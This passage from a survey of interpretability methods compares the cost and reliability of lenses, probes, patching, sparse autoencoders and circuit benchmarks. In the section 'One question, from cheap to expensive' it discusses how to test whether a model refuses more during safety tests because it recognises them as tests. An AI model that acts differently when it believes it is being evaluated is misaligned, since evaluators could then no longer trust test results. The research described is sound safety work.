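| Top-activating examples | Neurons | What activates each neuron? | Observation | $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ for all neurons | 3,100 hours, or $12 for automated labels | The strongest examples are unusual |
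| Tuned lens | Directions | Which final answer does a state predict? | Observation | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | None | Skips intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | Directions | Which words does a state tend to produce? | Observation | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | None | Misses information that the model uses |
| Trained describer | Directions | What does a state contain, in sentences? | Observation | $7.4 \times 10^{16}$ | Model-written questions and answers | Guesses from the surrounding text |
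| Sparse autoencoder | Directions | Which features does a layer contain? | Observation | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ per layer | 2,000 hours, or $8 for automated labels | Latents vary with seed and size |
| Attention patterns | Circuits | Where does a head look? | Observation | $3.7 \times 10^{9}$ per prompt | None | Does not show what the head does |
| Attribution patching | Circuits | Which components probably matter? | Estimated intervention | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | Matched prompts | Misses saturated attention |
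| Edge attribution patching | Circuits | Which connections probably matter? | Estimated intervention | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ | Matched prompts | Misses edges with near-zero gradients |
| Mean ablation | Circuits | Does the answer depend on a head? | Intervention | $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ | Reference dataset | Later components compensate |
| Path patching | Circuits | Through which connection does a head act? | Intervention | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ per receiver | Manual search | Does not show what the connection carries |
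| Activation patching | Circuits | Which components carry the difference between two prompts? | Intervention | $8 \times 10^{14}$ | Matched prompts | Misses whatever both prompts share |
| Mask optimisation | Circuits | Which set of connections reproduces a behaviour? | Intervention | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | Matched prompts | Can find circuits that don't exist |
| ACDC | Circuits | Which connections can the model do without? | Intervention | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | Matched prompts | Keeps only one of two redundant heads |
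| Attribution graph | Circuits | How do latents produce one answer? | Both | $2 \times 10^{18}$, then $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ per graph | A few hours per prompt | The transcoder may work differently from the model |
| Weight-sparse training | Circuits | Which small circuit can do a task? | Both | $7.4 \times 10^{20}$ or more | A day per circuit | Explains only the sparse model |
| Interchange interventions | Algorithms | Does a proposed variable predict the effect of a swap? | Intervention | $7.4 \times 10^{12}$ for 1,000 pairs | A proposed algorithm | Rival algorithms may also pass |
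| Causal scrubbing | Algorithms | Does a hypothesis leave anything out? | Intervention | $4.1 \times 10^{13}$ for 1,000 prompts | A detailed hypothesis | Very broad hypotheses pass |
| Distributed alignment search | Algorithms | Which directions hold a variable? | Intervention | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ per layer and position | A proposed algorithm | Can activate an unused pathway |

On a model this small, human time usually exceeds computing time. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish any workload in the table except weight-sparse training within six hours. Reading every neuron's examples by hand would take a year and a half.

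AI agents may reduce that work. In Mechanist, a system from Wang and colleagues, one agent checks supported results by repeating them with other methods, datasets or models. This is sensible because the methods have different flaws, so a result that holds under a second method is less likely to come from a flaw in the first.

### Scaling to 32 billion parameters

Each pass of a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 258 times as many operations as a pass of GPT-2 small. A method that needs a fixed number of passes therefore needs about 258 times as much compute. Testing components one at a time increases compute by much more, because a larger model also has more components to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 9,504 possible connections between them, while Qwen3-32B has 4,096 heads and about 8.3 million possible connections.

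The table uses the same prompts and corpus as before. The autoencoder and transcoder have the same number of latents per dimension as the GPT-2 versions. The times are for one processor running at 100 trillion operations per second.

| Method | GPT-2 small | 32 billion parameters | Time for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, 100 pairs | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 seconds |
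| Linear probe, 10,000 prompts | $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 2 minutes |
| Top-activating examples, all neurons | $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 22 minutes |
| Patching every head at every position, 100 pairs | $8 \times 10^{14}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 16 hours |
| Jacobian lens | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 5 days |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 9 days |
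| Patching each connection between heads, 100 pairs | $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 3 months |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 100 million tokens | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 8 months |

A university group with a few processors can use lenses, probes, top-activating examples and attribution patching freely. It can also patch every head overnight and train an autoencoder for a few layers. Testing connections one at a time is impractical, but edge attribution patching takes only seconds.

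Memory may limit these methods more than the number of operations does. At two bytes per weight, the model alone fills 64 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100 processor, so computing gradients on longer prompts usually takes several processors. The transcoder would have about 3.6 trillion weights, over 100 times as many as the model, because the number of output connections grows with the square of the number of layers. A laboratory would therefore choose fewer latents and accept a worse approximation. Weight-sparse training is infeasible at this size, since its developers had trouble with far smaller models.

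### A contest between circuit methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared circuit methods on fixed tasks with a private test set. The tasks were indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

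Each method had to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The researchers measured the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit, with 0 for a model with every component ablated and 1 for the full model. They then calculated the average distance from full faithfulness across circuit sizes:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges, and lower scores are better. Another test used a small trained network with a known circuit to measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On this test, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

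| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
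| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The distances in the table are for indirect object identification. Across all the tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, and mask optimisation was competitive where the researchers could run it. Blending activations instead of inputs requires separate passes for each layer, so it takes about 12 times as many passes on GPT-2 small.

Exact patching required the most computation but did badly on two of these three tests. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it was slow, which may explain part of the result. It also measures the effect of each edge alone, which can poorly predict what happens when many edges are missing together. The researchers found that exact patching and optimal ablation became too slow as models grew, while mask optimisation needed too much memory.

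The distance score is a poor guide to how well a method finds the small circuits that people can read. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and everything from 1% upwards would score about 0.01, close to the best results in the table. The researchers also ablated edges with values from altered prompts, which favours methods that use the same values to find the circuit. EAP with mean ablation had a distance of 0.29 on GPT-2 small, far worse than the 0.03 in the table, but it recovered the known circuit slightly better, at 0.78.

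*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest later that year in which three teams tested eight more circuit methods on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a mask method. Another kept only edges whose effect had the same sign across resampled training data. Averaging produced the circuits that most strongly favoured the right answer, while the sign filter produced circuits closer to the full model on several tasks. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the filter's circuit was at a distance of 0.45 from the full model, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues did not compare computation, although averaging four methods requires running all four.

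### A contest between ways of finding variables

The benchmark's second part tested how well methods locate a variable from a proposed algorithm. The main score was interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted effect. The table gives accuracies for three of the variables, in per cent, averaged over layers and test sets.

| Features | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 2B | Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B |
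|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Individual coordinates | 66 | 63 | 47 |
| Autoencoder latents | 64 | 51 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 44 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learned its directions from the variable itself. Comparing coordinates with latents is fairer because the researchers trained a mask to select the best of each. Latents did no better than coordinates overall, so the autoencoder's extra training brought no benefit for these known variables.

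Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but most of them are coordinates of the residual stream, not units inside an MLP block. So the result doesn't test Cammarata's claim that MLP neurons are readable.

In the running task, GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads carry two signals: the position of the repeated name and the name itself. The best division of whole heads between the signals assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10. Distributed alignment search separated the signals better by using directions within the heads, which suggests that at least some heads carry both. It reduced the mean squared error in predicting the logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

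In the follow-up contest, one team added a nonlinear function to distributed alignment search during training. On Llama, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve for the carried digit. Arad and colleagues call for further controls, because a more flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

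Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods make a model include a chosen concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean:

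$$s = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{fluency}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{concept}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't make up for ruined grammar by mentioning the concept constantly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple alternatives, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

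In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that poor labels hurt the autoencoders' results. They relabelled latents for Gemma-2-9B using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball". A latent got a tag as its label if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens mainly when the post had that tag. The researchers kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

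With labels from several of the sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. They still did worse than prompting. Part of the improvement came from the new labels, because the gap with prompting nearly disappeared on the concept rating.

This is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence that an autoencoder can steer towards any concept a user chooses, because the researchers started from the latents that matched a tag best. They also generated 400 trial answers per latent, 20 at each of 20 strengths, to search for a good setting, which prompting doesn't require. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

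### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They chose conditions in which a ready-made set of concepts should help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Latent-based probes did better on some datasets. Because someone training a probe can try many kinds and combine them, the researchers also added latent-based probes to a collection of ordinary ones, and found no consistent improvement.

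*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers built a stronger baseline. It also reports that newer autoencoders had better reconstructions but did not necessarily make better probes.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Probes on autoencoder latents did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

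Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons all use concepts that people have already labelled, whereas autoencoders can suggest new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out other uses. But autoencoders should also be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used autoencoder latents to find and remove a classifier's reliance on gender in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. In a later test, simply deleting gendered words did well on the same task.

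*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests discovery more directly, using artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

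Two latents can have equally clear labels but very different effects on the output, so Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic studied whether researchers can predict which latents will steer the model by looking at each latent's connections to later parts of the model. If so, researchers could skip many trial runs.

### One question, from cheap to expensive

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and adding complexity only when they fail. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a 32-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests in safety tests partly because it represents them as tests.

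The researcher first writes pairs of requests that ask for the same thing, one in an obviously artificial setting and one with realistic details. If the model helps equally often with both, there is no difference to explain. Suppose it helps with 1% of the artificial requests and 12% of the realistic ones. If its written reasoning mentions a test, changing that part may be enough to show whether it affects the model's answers. If the reasoning never mentions a test, the researcher has reason to look inside the model.

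A lens is the natural next method if someone has already fitted one. Words such as "test" or "fictional" in its output on the artificial requests would suggest what to look for, but their absence would be inconclusive. A linear probe is a better test. Collecting activations from 400 requests of 1,000 tokens takes about four minutes, so most of the work is in matching the pairs for length and style. The researcher should hold out entire kinds of scenario from training. If the probe fails on those, it has probably learned a writing style, and the researcher needs better data rather than a method that uses more compute.

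If a probe passes, an intervention is justified. The researcher removes the probe's direction and counts how often the model helps with 400 artificial requests, then repeats this with ten random directions. With answers of 500 tokens, the whole experiment takes about 77 minutes. If removing the probe's direction raises the rate of helping from 1% to 10% and removing the random directions leaves it near 1%, the model uses something along the probe's direction to refuse. If the random directions have the same effect, the edits are just damaging the model. A clear result is enough for many purposes, such as correcting a safety test.

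Finding the circuit is worthwhile if the researcher also needs to know what in the prompt triggers the representation. Attribution patching on 100 pairs takes another four minutes, and checking the 100 highest-scoring heads with exact patches takes just under two hours.

An autoencoder is a reasonable choice if removing the direction raises the rate to only 4% and further probes find nothing, because much of the difference is then still unexplained. Its latents might point to a concept nobody had labelled, such as role-play. Training one takes nine days on one processor, but this is unnecessary if somebody has already published one for that layer. Distributed alignment search makes sense only once there is a specific algorithm to test, such as one with separate variables for "this is a test" and "this request is harmful".

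### Where laboratories put their effort

Google DeepMind's team has largely adopted this approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. It still supports curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check whether the result is useful.

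In the 1 December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet represents a situation as a test. In that work, simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. This is one case, but it agrees with the results on probing and steering above.

Anthropic still invests in methods for decomposing models. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson presented autoencoders that work on averages over a whole conversation turn instead of single tokens, and the J++ lens followed in October. OpenAI's weight-sparse models and Goodfire's work on neurons are also meant to give a fuller account of what a network computes. Barez and colleagues count the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six research orientations. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing behaviour to its causes over time, training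 models to explain themselves, and automating the research.

The main argument for continued reverse-engineering is that proxy tasks can reward the wrong work. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, researchers who look inside a model do extra work but are judged against methods that skip it. Projects then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum adds that the most important breakthroughs rarely had a predictable use, and that Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would change the world.

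The comparison with Newton is weak support for any particular project, because it leaves out the many cases where curiosity-driven research led nowhere. The objection about baselines is stronger. A proxy task needs a known right answer, so it favours methods for finding what researchers can already describe. If the greatest danger is a mechanism that nobody has thought to label, a method for finding it could do worse than other methods in every comparison described here and still be worth developing. Its supporters would still need to show that it works, for example by hiding an unusual mechanism in a model and asking another team to find it.
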